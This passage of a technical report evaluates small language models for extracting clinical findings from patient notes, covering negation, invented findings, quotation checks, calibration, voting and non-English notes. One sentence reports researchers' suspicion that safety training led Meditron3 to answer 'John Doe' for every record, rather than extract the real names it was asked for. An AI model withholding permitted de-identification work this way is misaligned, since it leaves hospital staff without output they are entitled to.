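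Small models can learn the distinction from labelled examples. In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a public set of clinical notes in which people had marked each finding's status. The table compares the fine-tuned model with BioBERT, a medical encoder trained on the same task, and with GPT-4o given only a prompt. A perfect score is 1.

| Status of the finding | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | BioBERT, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, prompt only |
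|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.891 |
| Someone else's | 0.943 | 0.913 | 0.805 |
| Hypothetical | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.677 |
| Possible | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.692 |

Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical language software. They had to disguise the notes, including medical terms, before sending them to GPT-4o, and this may have lowered the model's scores. NegEx, the rule-based method that Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, scored 0.897 on absent findings, counting only those it could match.

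This test was easier than extraction because the models were given each finding and only had to decide its status. It didn't include Llama without fine-tuning, so we can't predict from it how a freshly downloaded model would do. The fine-tuned Llama was less accurate when given the whole document than when given the two sentences on either side of the finding.

### Past illnesses and relatives' illnesses

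"Father died of lung cancer" contains no negation, so a model that handles "denies" perfectly can still record the cancer as the patient's. The cue that a finding belongs to a relative or to the past may also be far from the finding, in a heading such as "Family history" or "Past medical history". *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, a study of COVID symptoms, traces several false reports to software that ignored section headings.

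Even very large models make this mistake. In *LLM StructCore*, Zabolotnii (2026) used Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, to summarise 80 emergency notes, then used fixed rules to turn the summaries into a 134-item form. The form wrongly recorded active cancer for 18 notes. Causes included mentions of cancer screening or a family history of cancer. A rule that required evidence of current disease, such as chemotherapy, reduced the number of errors from 18 to four.

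Models can also miss findings that are in the note. In the COVID study, models treated diarrhoea as absent when the sentence ended with "resolved", although the patient had had it. This counts as a miss only if the form covers the whole illness rather than just today's symptoms, so the prompt has to specify the period.

Overall accuracy barely drops when a model confuses patients with relatives. In the data that Kocaman and colleagues used, only 131 of 12,592 findings belonged to someone other than the patient, so a model that assigned all 131 to the patient would lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

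### Conclusions the note does not draw

When asked for a patient's sex in the cirrhosis study, Llama 2 relied on which sex more often has the patient's symptoms rather than on pronouns in the text. The answer may well have been right, but a reader couldn't find support for it in the note. A form shouldn't accept this kind of inference, even if it permits reasonable ones.

*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) sorts 104 of a language model's apparent false positives by cause, using biomedical texts rather than clinical notes. In 17.3% of cases, the text supported the model's answer and the reference labels were incomplete. Another 26.9% were inferences that went beyond the text, and 29.8% turned a partial cue into a broader claim. Just 10.6% were responses to a word without regard to its meaning. The sample came from only 20 passages, so these shares are rough.

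Das and colleagues counted two types of invention in summaries of 100 real discharge reports from MIMIC-IV. Unsupported facts have no basis in the report, and contradicted facts conflict with it. The study used GPT-4 as the main judge and checked a sample manually. The paper doesn't give the temperature.

| Model | Unsupported | Contradicted | Average length (characters) | Inventions per 1,000 characters |
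|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 (3.8B) | 150 | 111 | 1,695 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 92 | 30 | 778 | 1.6 |
| MistralLite (7B) | 86 | 43 | 1,400 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA (7B) | 85 | 37 | 993 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 85 | 27 | 674 | 1.7 |
| Gemma2 (9B) | 75 | 25 | 621 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 (16B) | 46 | 102 | 1,010 | 1.5 |

Six of the seven models added facts more often than they contradicted the report. Das and colleagues single out Phi3 as unreliable because it had the most inventions of both types. But Phi3 also ignored the 1,000-character limit and wrote more than twice as much as Llama 3.1. It ranks in the middle of the group in the last column, which is calculated from the paper's totals. A model that writes more has more chances to invent something, which is one reason to ask for a list instead of a summary.

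Fine-tuning can make unsupported additions more common if the training texts contain them. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled its unsupported additions, to 57, most of them conditions, procedures and medications. A likely reason is that clinicians include things they know about a patient from elsewhere, so the model learns to add details that its input lacks. Training on labels that are each tied to a passage in the note avoids this problem.

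### Asking the model to reason first

Many prompts tell the model to think step by step. This can help with arithmetic, but it carries a risk in extraction. If the model writes that breathlessness on the stairs suggests heart failure, it becomes more likely to answer "heart failure: present".

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from 95 models on 87 tasks. The tasks used real clinical records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages, and each dataset's existing reference answers served for scoring. The models generally ran at temperature zero. Answering step by step lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models, but its effect on small models varied widely.

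| Small model | Change in score with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | +6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −5.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | −9.8% |
| Ministral-8B | −14.7% |
| BioMistral-7B | −46.9% |

Wu and colleagues found that the loss grew with the length of the reasoning and was smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical concepts in the source text. Numbers and abbreviations were common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. A clinician who reviewed some of the errors found cases where models had treated past conditions as current.

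However, the results on length and the clinician's review cover only GPT-4o and three models of 70 or 72 billion parameters. The errors the clinician reviewed came from predicting deaths and making diagnoses, which require more inference than extraction. Some of the lower scores may also reflect unreadable answers, because one analysis excluded models that gave valid answers 90% of the time or less.

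The results don't apply to every kind of reasoning. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B to reason before answering, and users can turn this off. With a prompt that asked only for the answer, the model scored 40.0 with reasoning on and 33.9 with it off. The cirrhosis researchers tried a more limited approach, making Llama 2 quote the relevant passage before each yes or no. This improved only the results for liver cirrhosis, but it didn't worsen the others, and it gave readers a passage to check. A clinic can try requiring quotations before it tries free reasoning.

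### Copied items and default values

A small model may take findings from the worked example in its prompt, which describes another patient, and report them as the current patient's. This happened in the cirrhosis study when the researchers put the example in the part of the prompt that Llama 2 treats as instructions. Accuracy fell sharply until they moved the example. An easy way to check for this error is to put an unusual finding in the example and search the output for it.

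A model may also copy from the list of permitted labels. In the ALS study by Marchal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B reported 1,400 false labels across 200 note sections. Its output was completely right for 63 sections, so the other 137 averaged about ten false labels each. This clustering is consistent with the model sometimes copying stretches of the 85-label list, but misinterpreting a section could also lead it to add many labels at once.

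Small models can fill in a default value when a form has a field for something the note doesn't mention. In one summary that Das and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5 gave the patient's age as 45, although the age was left blank in the report.

The results in *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues, 2026) make it possible to count invented findings. The study used 290 real notes from an emergency department in Turin, which clinicians had labelled for 134 items. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which the paper calls both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, answered each item in a separate request at temperature zero. The model could always answer "unknown", which was correct for 96.4% of items.

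The model filled in values for about 6% of the items that the notes didn't document, and it gave the right value for 43% of the items that they did document. For an average note, that means eight invented values and two correct ones. Answering "unknown" for every item would have been 96.3% accurate, compared with 92.0% for the model.

The model tested by Kaczmarek and colleagues gave a value for at least 7.5% of the items, although the notes documented only 3.6%. They describe the model as cautious and inclined towards "unknown", but these figures suggest otherwise. They also report almost equal precision and recall, at 0.56 and 0.57, but those averages give every possible value equal weight, including the very common "unknown". A clinic should calculate precision on the filled-in values alone, which here was 21% at most.

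### Why studies disagree on which error dominates

Llama-3.1-8B's errors in the medication test by Pator were mostly omitted drugs, but in the ALS study it invented far more labels than it missed. Having a long set of labels to choose from may lead the model to report too much, while an open-ended list may let it stop too early. The Turin study is a useful third case because its model saw only one item at a time.

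| | Pator | Marchal and colleagues | Kaczmarek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task for the Llama model | Write a list of current drugs | Choose from 85 labels at once | Answer 134 items separately |
| Precision | 95–97% | 11% | 21% at most |
| Recall | 90–94% | 22% | 43% |
| Absent items per true finding | No fixed number | 21 | 27 |
| Absent items reported as findings | No fixed number | 8.6% | 6.2% |

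A long list of labels in the prompt can't fully explain why models invent findings. The Turin prompt had no such list, yet the model invented values for absent items almost as often as in the ALS study. A long list also affects some models more than others. All 26 models in the ALS study received the same 85 labels, but the number of false labels they reported ranged from none to 1,479. Eighteen reported more false labels than true ones, but only seven invented more findings than they missed.

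The number of absent items explains more. Inventions outnumber misses when:

absent items per true finding × share of absent items reported > 1 − recall

A model with 80% recall misses one in five true findings. If the form has 20 absent items for every true finding, inventions outnumber misses once the model falsely reports more than 1% of the absent items. With two absent items per true finding, the threshold is 10%. A model with the same recall and false-report rate on two forms can therefore make mostly inventions on one and mostly omissions on the other.

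Clinical forms are often this sparse. In *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms* (2025), only 10–15% of the items had a value, so there were roughly six to nine absent items for each one present. Common symptoms have fewer absences for each true case, which may be why, in *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, models usually missed these symptoms more often than they invented them.

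Several rival explanations do less well:

- **Model age.** Llama-3.1-8B made opposite errors in the medication and ALS studies, so its age can't account for the reversal. Age may still affect how often a model invents findings.
- **Prompt length.** Pator's records were sometimes longer than 32,000 tokens and led to few inventions, while the Turin notes averaged 131 words and led to many. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction*, errors rose with the number of items the system reported (a correlation of 0.53) more than with the length of the transcript (0.24).
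- **Scoring rules.** If incomplete reference labels accounted for 17.3% of the false labels in the ALS study, as they did in the biomedical sample, Llama-3.1-8B would still have about 1,160 inventions against 618 misses.

The difficulty of the text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Pator's synthetic records marked every prescription as active or not, whereas the ALS and Turin notes were real prose. Llama's recall was also much lower on the real notes, so those notes may have been harder for it to interpret.

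Zabolotnii's system comes closest to a test of the open list. MedGemma 4B summarised ten emergency notes under nine broad headings, and fixed rules then filled in the 134-item form. The system got 57 values right, invented 13 and missed 22. In the ALS study, MedGemma 4B got 78 labels right, invented 1,114 and missed 711. This fits the idea that writing a summary first reduces over-reporting, but the comparison is weak because the studies used different notes, the rules removed some unsupported answers, and Zabolotnii used the ten notes for debugging. MedGemma may also have had extra training, since Zabolotnii calls it the "student" of larger models.

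The most likely explanation is that a sparse form gives the model many chances to invent a finding, and that naming a finding in the prompt may make the model more likely to report it. An open list offers fewer chances, but the model has to decide when the list is complete. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which ran the same model on the same notes with both a form and an open list.

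A clinic can run that comparison on its own labelled notes. It can also run the model on a twenty-item form, then again after adding fifty items it knows are absent from the notes. If the model falsely reports the same share of absent items on both forms, the longer form produces more invented findings only because it has more absent items. If the share rises among the original twenty items, the form's length is causing the model to over-report, and the clinic has a reason to split the form into shorter requests.

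## Checking and correcting the extracted findings

Splitting a form into shorter requests may reduce a model's errors, but some will remain. A clinic can check the findings after extraction or train the model to make fewer mistakes. Most checks catch invented findings better than missed ones, because an invented finding leaves an entry that software or a person can inspect.

### Quotations from the note

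The simplest check is to make the model quote the words in the note that support each finding. A short program searches the note for those words. If the words aren't there, the program can delete the finding, change it to "not documented" or send it to a person. The search takes a fraction of a second and needs no second model, although the quotations make the output longer. The table shows how the check would handle four extraction errors from the note about the 58-year-old man with a cough.

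| Model's error | Quotation it gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin: present | "takes warfarin" | Caught, because the note has no such words |
| Chest pain: present | "chest pain" | Not caught, although he denied it |
| Lung cancer: present | "lung cancer" | Not caught, although it was his father's |
| Lisinopril left out | None | Not caught, because there is nothing to search for |

False findings seem to come with genuine quotations more often than without them. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding to look for six bowel-related symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer in 578 real notes from Dallas, labelled by one clinician. Software compared each quotation with the note, and the same Llama model then judged whether the quotation supported the finding. These checks flagged 367 of 4,033 answers. The model judged that the quotation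 did not support the finding in 222 of these, while at most 67 had a missing, weak or untraceable quotation. In one case, the model reported abdominal pain but accurately quoted a passage about rectal bleeding.

The system then revised the flagged answers in up to five rounds. Precision rose from 76.4% to 84.9%, as false reports fell from roughly 153 to 88. Recall stayed at about 70%, with just over 200 findings missed both before and after, even though the system also searched the note for evidence against each "no". Of the 133 answers that changed, 98 became right and 35 became wrong. A rule-based program that needs much less computing power had almost the same precision (84.6%), but its recall was only 61.3%.

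A true finding can fail the quotation check because some models copy text inaccurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models synthetic questions about clinical guidelines and required a verbatim quotation for every claim. Only 69% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight commercial model, matched the source. The much larger Claude Opus 5 gave verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Searching the same guidelines for better quotations raised that share to 85.1%, so most of the other claims were supportable. Partial support should be less of a problem in extraction, because a single checklist item contains fewer details than these claims. The matching program should ignore differences in capitals, spacing and quotation marks, or it will reject true findings.

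A model doesn't have to copy text if software numbers the lines first. The model returns the numbers of the relevant lines, and the software displays them. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeLLM* on clinical guidelines rather than patient notes, using open-weight models of 32 and 120 billion parameters at temperature zero. On 96 questions about acute care, the larger model's line-number answers contained 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85% when it copied sentences. However, precision on medical terms fell from 80% to 56%, because the answers were more than twice as long. Three clinicians who reviewed the line-number answers found no major omissions, but 29% of the answers included material that the question didn't call for.

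The gain in recall may have little to do with line numbers. The line-number prompt called for as many relevant lines as possible, including any the model was unsure about, whereas the copying prompt called for the minimum. The method does guarantee that the displayed text comes from the source. On patient notes, it would also help reviewers by showing them the whole line "Denies chest pain" instead of just "chest pain". Small models may need testing with this method first, since the ones in Corbeil and colleagues' study of doctors' orders sometimes produced run-on lists of line numbers.

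### Rules applied after extraction

Ordinary code can convert units, reject impossible values and calculate scores more reliably than a small model. It can also prevent information missing from the note from being treated as a normal result. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this on six clinical risk calculators. A language model marked each input as present, absent or unknown and gave a quotation for it. If the quotation wasn't in the note, the code changed the input to unknown. The code then calculated every score that was still possible.

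One of the calculators was the HEART score for chest pain, in which 0–3 points means low risk and 4–6 means moderate risk. If a note documents two points but not troponin, a blood test worth up to two more, the total could be two to four. The patient could be at low or moderate risk, so the code prompts the clinician for the troponin result. If the note documents zero points, the total would be at most two, which is low risk whatever the troponin result, so the code doesn't prompt the clinician.

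The main test used 1,200 synthetic emergency notes that a Claude model had written from lists of known facts. A simulated clinician answered the questions. These results are for Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extractor.

| | Unknown kept separate | Unknown treated as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Patients placed in too low a category | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Questions per patient | 0.92 | 0.21 |

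Vera Zúñiga also ran Qwen3.5-9B on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. It missed 17% of the findings that the notes explicitly denied, but it marked them as unknown rather than present. The code therefore prompted the clinician for any that could affect the category. The clinician's answers corrected these misses, and the final category was correct for 99.8% of patients.

Those 17% would stay unknown if there were no clinician to ask, as would usually be the case for a registry built from old notes. Even a clinician may not know the answer. When the simulated clinician could not answer 10% of questions and answered another 5% wrongly, accuracy with Haiku fell to 87.0%, mostly because the code left cases undecided. Real text is also less complete. In 584 published case reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the risk category in only 52% of cases, and in 13% for the HEART score.

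Rules can also detect answers that contradict each other. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, Mallick and Roy (2026) wrote nine such rules for real reports on oral cavity cancer from a hospital in Kolkata. One rule flags a report if the answers describe cancer spreading outside a lymph node but give the number of cancerous nodes as zero. The reference answers came from a clinical database whose values a clinician and a pathologist had checked against the reports.

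Answers from Qwen3.5-9B, running locally at temperature zero, broke at least one rule in 66 of 1,113 reports. But about 1,050 reports had at least one wrong answer, so the rules missed nearly all the reports with errors. The database itself broke a rule in 23 reports, so a contradiction can also come from the report or the reference. These rules take almost no computation to run, but they should flag a report for a person to review rather than change the answer automatically.

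### Probabilities and selective review

If staff can't check every answer, they can check the ones the model is least sure about. This works only if the model's probabilities are meaningful. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90% are correct. The usual measure groups answers by probability and averages the gaps:

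Expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average probability|

Suppose half of a model's answers have an average probability of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have an average probability of 0.70 and are right 60% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.075.

Mallick and Roy mainly studied decision models, a type of language model that appeared in September 2026. A decision model receives a report and a question with a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They tested two open-weight decision models, Tev1 with 4 billion parameters and Nimble with 9 billion, on 25 fields per report. Tev1 got 91.7% of answers right, almost the same as Qwen3.5-9B (91.8%), and took 15 seconds per report, compared with 61 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B on the same machine. Nimble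 got 86.2% right. Both models' probabilities closely matched how often their answers were right, with calibration errors of 0.026 for Tev1 and 0.022 for Nimble.

A clinic can choose a threshold, accept the answers above it and review the rest. The table applies this to Tev1's 27,825 answers. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Lowest probability accepted | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted | Answers to review per report |
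|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 91.7% | about 2,310 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 69.7% | 97.7% | about 450 | 7–8 |
| 0.95 | 60.0% | 98.9% | about 180 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.95, a reviewer who made no mistakes would raise overall accuracy to 99.3%. The doubtful answers are spread across the reports, so reviewing only those answers saves less work than it seems to. At any threshold of 0.8 or higher, at least 89% of reports had an answer to review, and someone would have to open each of them.

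A threshold also can't catch errors that the model makes confidently. In 532 reports, the surgeon had removed no bone, so the right answer about bone invasion was "bone not resected". Tev1 never chose that option and answered "not involved" instead. Its answers on this field had an average probability of 84.5%, but only 50.3% of them were right. This failure wasn't visible in the calibration error across all 25 fields, which was low. A clinic therefore has to compare probability with accuracy for each field, using its own labelled notes.

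The number of questions per request also has to match routine use, because it can greatly affect some models' accuracy. On 200 reports, Nimble's accuracy on tumour stage was 49% when each request contained all 25 questions and 85% when it contained two. Tev1's accuracy was 99% in both cases.

A model's low confidence is a poor guide to which findings it missed. Hooman and colleagues identified 571 "no" answers in which Llama-3.1-8B had low confidence. Only 53 were actual misses, about a quarter of all the misses in the study, so a person would have to check about eleven answers to recover each finding. When the system reviewed these answers instead, it recovered five findings and added 35 false ones.

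The token probabilities of ordinary language models can serve the same purpose, but their calibration varies widely. In multiple-choice tests on real patient records, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* found calibration errors of 0.059 for Qwen3-4B, 0.186 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.238 for Gemma 3 4B. A clinic can correct some of this error using labelled notes. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a constant chosen to make the probabilities fit the observed accuracy, which leaves the most probable answer unchanged. Vera Zúñiga used temperature scaling and a second adjustment to reduce Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error to 0.002, though on clean synthetic notes where few answers were wrong.

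### Training against both kinds of error

Fine-tuning can reduce missed and invented findings together. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut invented findings by 89.9% and missed ones by 88.9% in Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters. The study used notes that medical students wrote in a US licensing exam, in which ten expert annotators had marked the findings.

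The training had two phases, starting with ordinary fine-tuning. In the second phase, the model extracted findings itself, and the training penalised it for wrong findings it was confident about and for findings it missed. The penalty for misses was weighted more heavily because recall was lower than precision after the first phase. The counts below come from 1,839 test notes containing 20,360 marked findings.

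| Version of Mistral Nemo | Invented | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 3,081 | 6,376 |
| First phase only, 100 training notes | 465 | 957 |
| Both phases, 700 training notes | 311 | 708 |

The headline reductions compare the last row with the first, so the baseline is a model with no training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes had already removed about 85% of both kinds of error. The model in the last row was also trained on seven times as many notes, so the table doesn't show how much the penalties contributed. With 700 training notes in both cases, the second phase raised F1 from 0.963 to 0.981. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the second phase trained the model further.

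In this study, a filter checked the output of every version of the model, including the untrained one, and removed findings whose words weren't in the note. The findings counted as invented were therefore rarely made-up text, and some were correct. For example, the model found "Denies dyspnea" in a note where the annotators had marked only "negative shortness of breath", which means the same thing.

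The second phase made calibration worse. The model's F1 on individual findings rose to 0.986 but its average confidence stayed at 0.84, so the calibration error grew from 0.060 to 0.147. An underconfident model is safer than an overconfident one, but a clinic that kept its old review threshold would check many correct answers.

These results make it hard to predict how well the method would work on hospital notes, because all the notes described the same ten invented cases and the model had seen other students' notes on each test case during training. The team also used data-centre graphics cards. A clinic would do better to start with ordinary fine-tuning, which accounted for most of the improvement, and add the penalties only if too many errors remain.

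### Asking the question in different words

Comparing a model's answers to two wordings of the same prompt can reveal unclear items on a form. A clinic can also run both wordings in routine use and send any conflicting answers to a person. Running both doubles the computing time but needs no second model.

The Finnish study tested models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients, with each question worded two ways, using deterministic decoding. An oncologist with six years' experience in breast cancer made the reference labels. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, is far larger than the small models this report covers. An oncologist reviewed its apparent errors on the first wording and judged 48 of them clinically significant, or 2.9% of its answers to that wording. On 16 questions (0.96%), the model answered one wording correctly and made a clinically significant error on the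 other.

A second wording could expose the serious errors behind those 16 conflicts, but most serious errors didn't produce a conflict. In at least 32 of the 48 cases, the model must have answered the second wording wrongly too. The two wordings gave different answers to only about 45 questions, and one answer was right in 38 of those, so the model must have given the same wrong answer twice in most of the 32 cases.

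At the published rates for small models, a model that is wrong on 20.1% of questions and changes its answer on only 5.8% must repeat its wrong answer on at least 14.3% of all questions.

| Model | Wrong on first wording | Answer changed with second wording | Wrong and unchanged, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.4% | 16.8% | 10.6% |

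For Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing would expose at most 29% of the errors. Agreement between two wordings is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Combining two models

A second model may find what the first one misses. Suppose two models each miss 200 of 1,000 true findings, or 20%. If their misses were independent, the second model would also miss 20% of the 200 findings the first one missed. Accepting every finding that either model reports would then leave 40 missed, or 4%.

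The two models' misses are unlikely to be independent, because both models have trouble with the same vague phrases and long lists. If the first model misses 200 of 1,000 findings and the second misses 60% of those, 120 findings, or 12% of the total, remain missed. If the second model misses all 200, the miss rate stays at 20%.

False findings also add up. Suppose the form also has 20,000 absent items and each model falsely reports 2% of them, or 400. The table compares accepting findings that either model reports with accepting only those that both report. In the shared-error columns, the second model repeats 60% of the first one's misses and 60% of its false findings.

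| Findings accepted | Missed, independent errors | False, independent errors | Missed, shared errors | False, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Either model's | 40 | 792 | 120 | 560 |
| Only those from both | 360 | 8 | 280 | 240 |

If two models make independent errors, accepting every finding that either model reports lowers precision from 67% to 55%, since 792 of the 1,752 reported findings are false. Accepting only the findings that both models report removes most false findings but misses more true ones than using one model alone. Both options work less well when the models make the same errors. As when choosing a single model, the better option depends on whether staff will check the reported findings.

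Good evidence shows that language models share errors, though most of it comes from outside medicine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. The study didn't measure how often two models miss the same clinical finding, so the 60% in the worked example is only an illustration. When an item has only two possible values, two wrong models always agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

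Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

Repeated answers from one model have the same weakness. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that more votes help only when the model is more likely to give the right answer than its most common wrong one. Otherwise, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The team ran Llama-3-8B repeatedly at temperature 1 on 500 real heart surgery notes, with labels taken by hand from echocardiogram reports. Voting raised accuracy on the severity of a leaking mitral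 valve from 70% to 74%, but left accuracy on the heart's pumping function at 94%. Answers became more trustworthy when the system gave one only if a large majority of the votes agreed, but this left more questions unanswered.

Combining systems seems to work better when their methods differ. In *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025), a vote among language models and trained encoders had an F1 of 0.902 on radiology reports, higher than any individual system. *Clinical Significance of Marital Status and Changes in Status* found that simple voting among older extraction models mainly improved precision, while improving recall required a trained BERT model.

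The second model also has to be good at what the first one does badly. When Mallick and Roy simulated sending Tev1's low-probability answers to Qwen3.5-9B, overall accuracy never rose above 92.7%, barely better than either model alone. Sending answers with a probability below 0.94 to GLM-5.3-flash, which was 98.6% accurate alone, raised overall accuracy to 98.2%. But GLM ran in the cloud, so a clinic that must keep its notes on site couldn't use this setup.

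Tev1 and Qwen had different strengths. Tev1 was right on 94.9% of answers about one pattern of tumour invasion, compared with 39.9% for Qwen, but Qwen was much better at measurements. Giving each field to the model that is more accurate on it may therefore work better than a vote, and it doesn't require running both models on every question.

A clinic can check whether a second model is worth running by testing both models on the same labelled notes and counting the findings that both miss. If each model misses 40 of 200 true findings and their errors are independent, both will miss about eight of the same findings. If that count is closer to 30, the second model recovers only about ten of the findings the first one missed, and the clinic can compare that gain with the number of false findings the second model adds.

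## Deciding whether a clinic with few resources can rely on a model

A model that misses one finding in ten may be good enough for counting cases but dangerous for updating a patient's record. Whether a clinic can rely on a model depends on how the clinic will use the findings, the language of its notes, its computer and how much time its staff have to check the output. Tests at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland showed that published scores help only if they come from a similar task.

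### Finding a planted sentence and finding an illness

The Lausanne hospital could not send patient data to outside services and had three old graphics cards. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, the hospital's researchers tested six open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on real French records. The models received instructions without examples and ran with greedy decoding. Three of the tasks involved extraction.

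For the easiest task, the researchers took 500 discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words and added two sentences to half of them. "The dinosaur is called Jackson" came a quarter of the way through, and "Jackson is purple" three-quarters of the way through. The model had to say what colour the dinosaur was. The second task was to find personal identifiers, such as names and telephone numbers, in 3,687 annotated records. The third used 400 oncology letters in which experts had marked twelve kinds of immune-related adverse event, which are side effects of cancer drugs that activate the immune system. The table gives F1 scores.

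| Model | Planted sentences | Personal identifiers | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.998 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 0.997 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Falcon3 (10B) | 0.977 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Phi4 (14B) | 0.928 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Meditron3 (8B) | 0.887 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 (14B) | 0.760 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Trained encoder | – | 0.94 | – |

The dinosaur test is easy because nothing else in a discharge letter resembles the answer, so a model has no colour to report by mistake when the planted sentences are absent. Five of the six models had 100% precision. No letter rules out a dinosaur or attributes one to a relative, as it might with a disease. There is also only one thing to find, so the test doesn't check whether a model can produce a complete list.

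Adverse events are harder to extract because the model has to detect the illness and also determine whether the treatment caused it. An oncology letter may mention diabetes that the patient has had for twenty years, which doesn't count as an adverse event. This may be why three of the six models scored zero on diabetes. The best score for any single event was 0.67, for pancreatitis, and no model scored above 0.09 on rheumatological events.

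The dinosaur test was also a poor guide to which model to choose. Llama 3.1 came first on it but fifth on adverse events, and Phi4, the best model on adverse events, came fourth on it. A clinic can still use such a test to rule a model out. Meditron3-Phi4 missed the planted answer in 39% of cases, so it would probably miss real findings in long letters too.

Five of the six models scored zero for names, and Meditron3 answered "John Doe" for every record. The Lausanne researchers suspect that safety training made it avoid real names, but they had no version without that training for comparison. The encoder had the advantage of being trained on 3,010 annotated documents from the same hospital. The overall scores, 0.34 for Phi4 and 0.94 for the encoder, also don't seem to use the same kind of average. A plain average over the seven published identifier types gives 0.39 and 0.90, which is still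 a very large gap.

Small models may still be able to extract adverse events despite these results. The researchers expect that examples in the prompt would help, and they tested none of the models released in 2026. They also published only F1 scores for adverse events, so a reader can't tell whether the models mostly missed events or invented them. But a hospital that ran only the dinosaur test would have been very confident about installing Llama 3.1.

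### The language of the notes

Two studies tested small models in languages with less training text than English. *Small Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Information Extraction in Low-Resource Languages* (Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani, Yousefian and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 real, anonymised transcripts, which operators had written in Persian, from a telephone line for cancer patients in palliative care in Isfahan, Iran. The extraction form had 13 yes-or-no items, such as pain, seizures and trouble with insurance. Two of the researchers made the reference labels and cross-checked each other's work, and a third settled disagreements.

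Aya-expanse-8B, a multilingual model, first translated the calls into English. Five other models then read the English text, with three examples in the prompt and random sampling turned off. The median recall across the 13 items was 0.61 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma found only 14% of urinary complaints. Most models recognised fever and pain well, but all were worse at recognising requests for a doctor's visit. The extraction step was deterministic, but the translation ran at a temperature of 0.3, so a second run could produce different English text and therefore different findings.

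The Dutch study, *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Information Extraction in Resource-Constrained Settings* (Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), tested nine open-weight models on DRAGON, a benchmark of 28 tasks built from 28,824 annotated medical reports from five care centres. The models ran at temperature zero, were quantised to 4 bits and were given no examples. In a separate test, three of them translated the reports into English before answering. Each score below is an average of several different measures, and a perfect score is 1.

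| Model | Dutch text | Translated text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.760 | – |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.751 | 0.533 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.688 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.588 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.271 | – |
| Encoder trained on the tasks | 0.819 | – |

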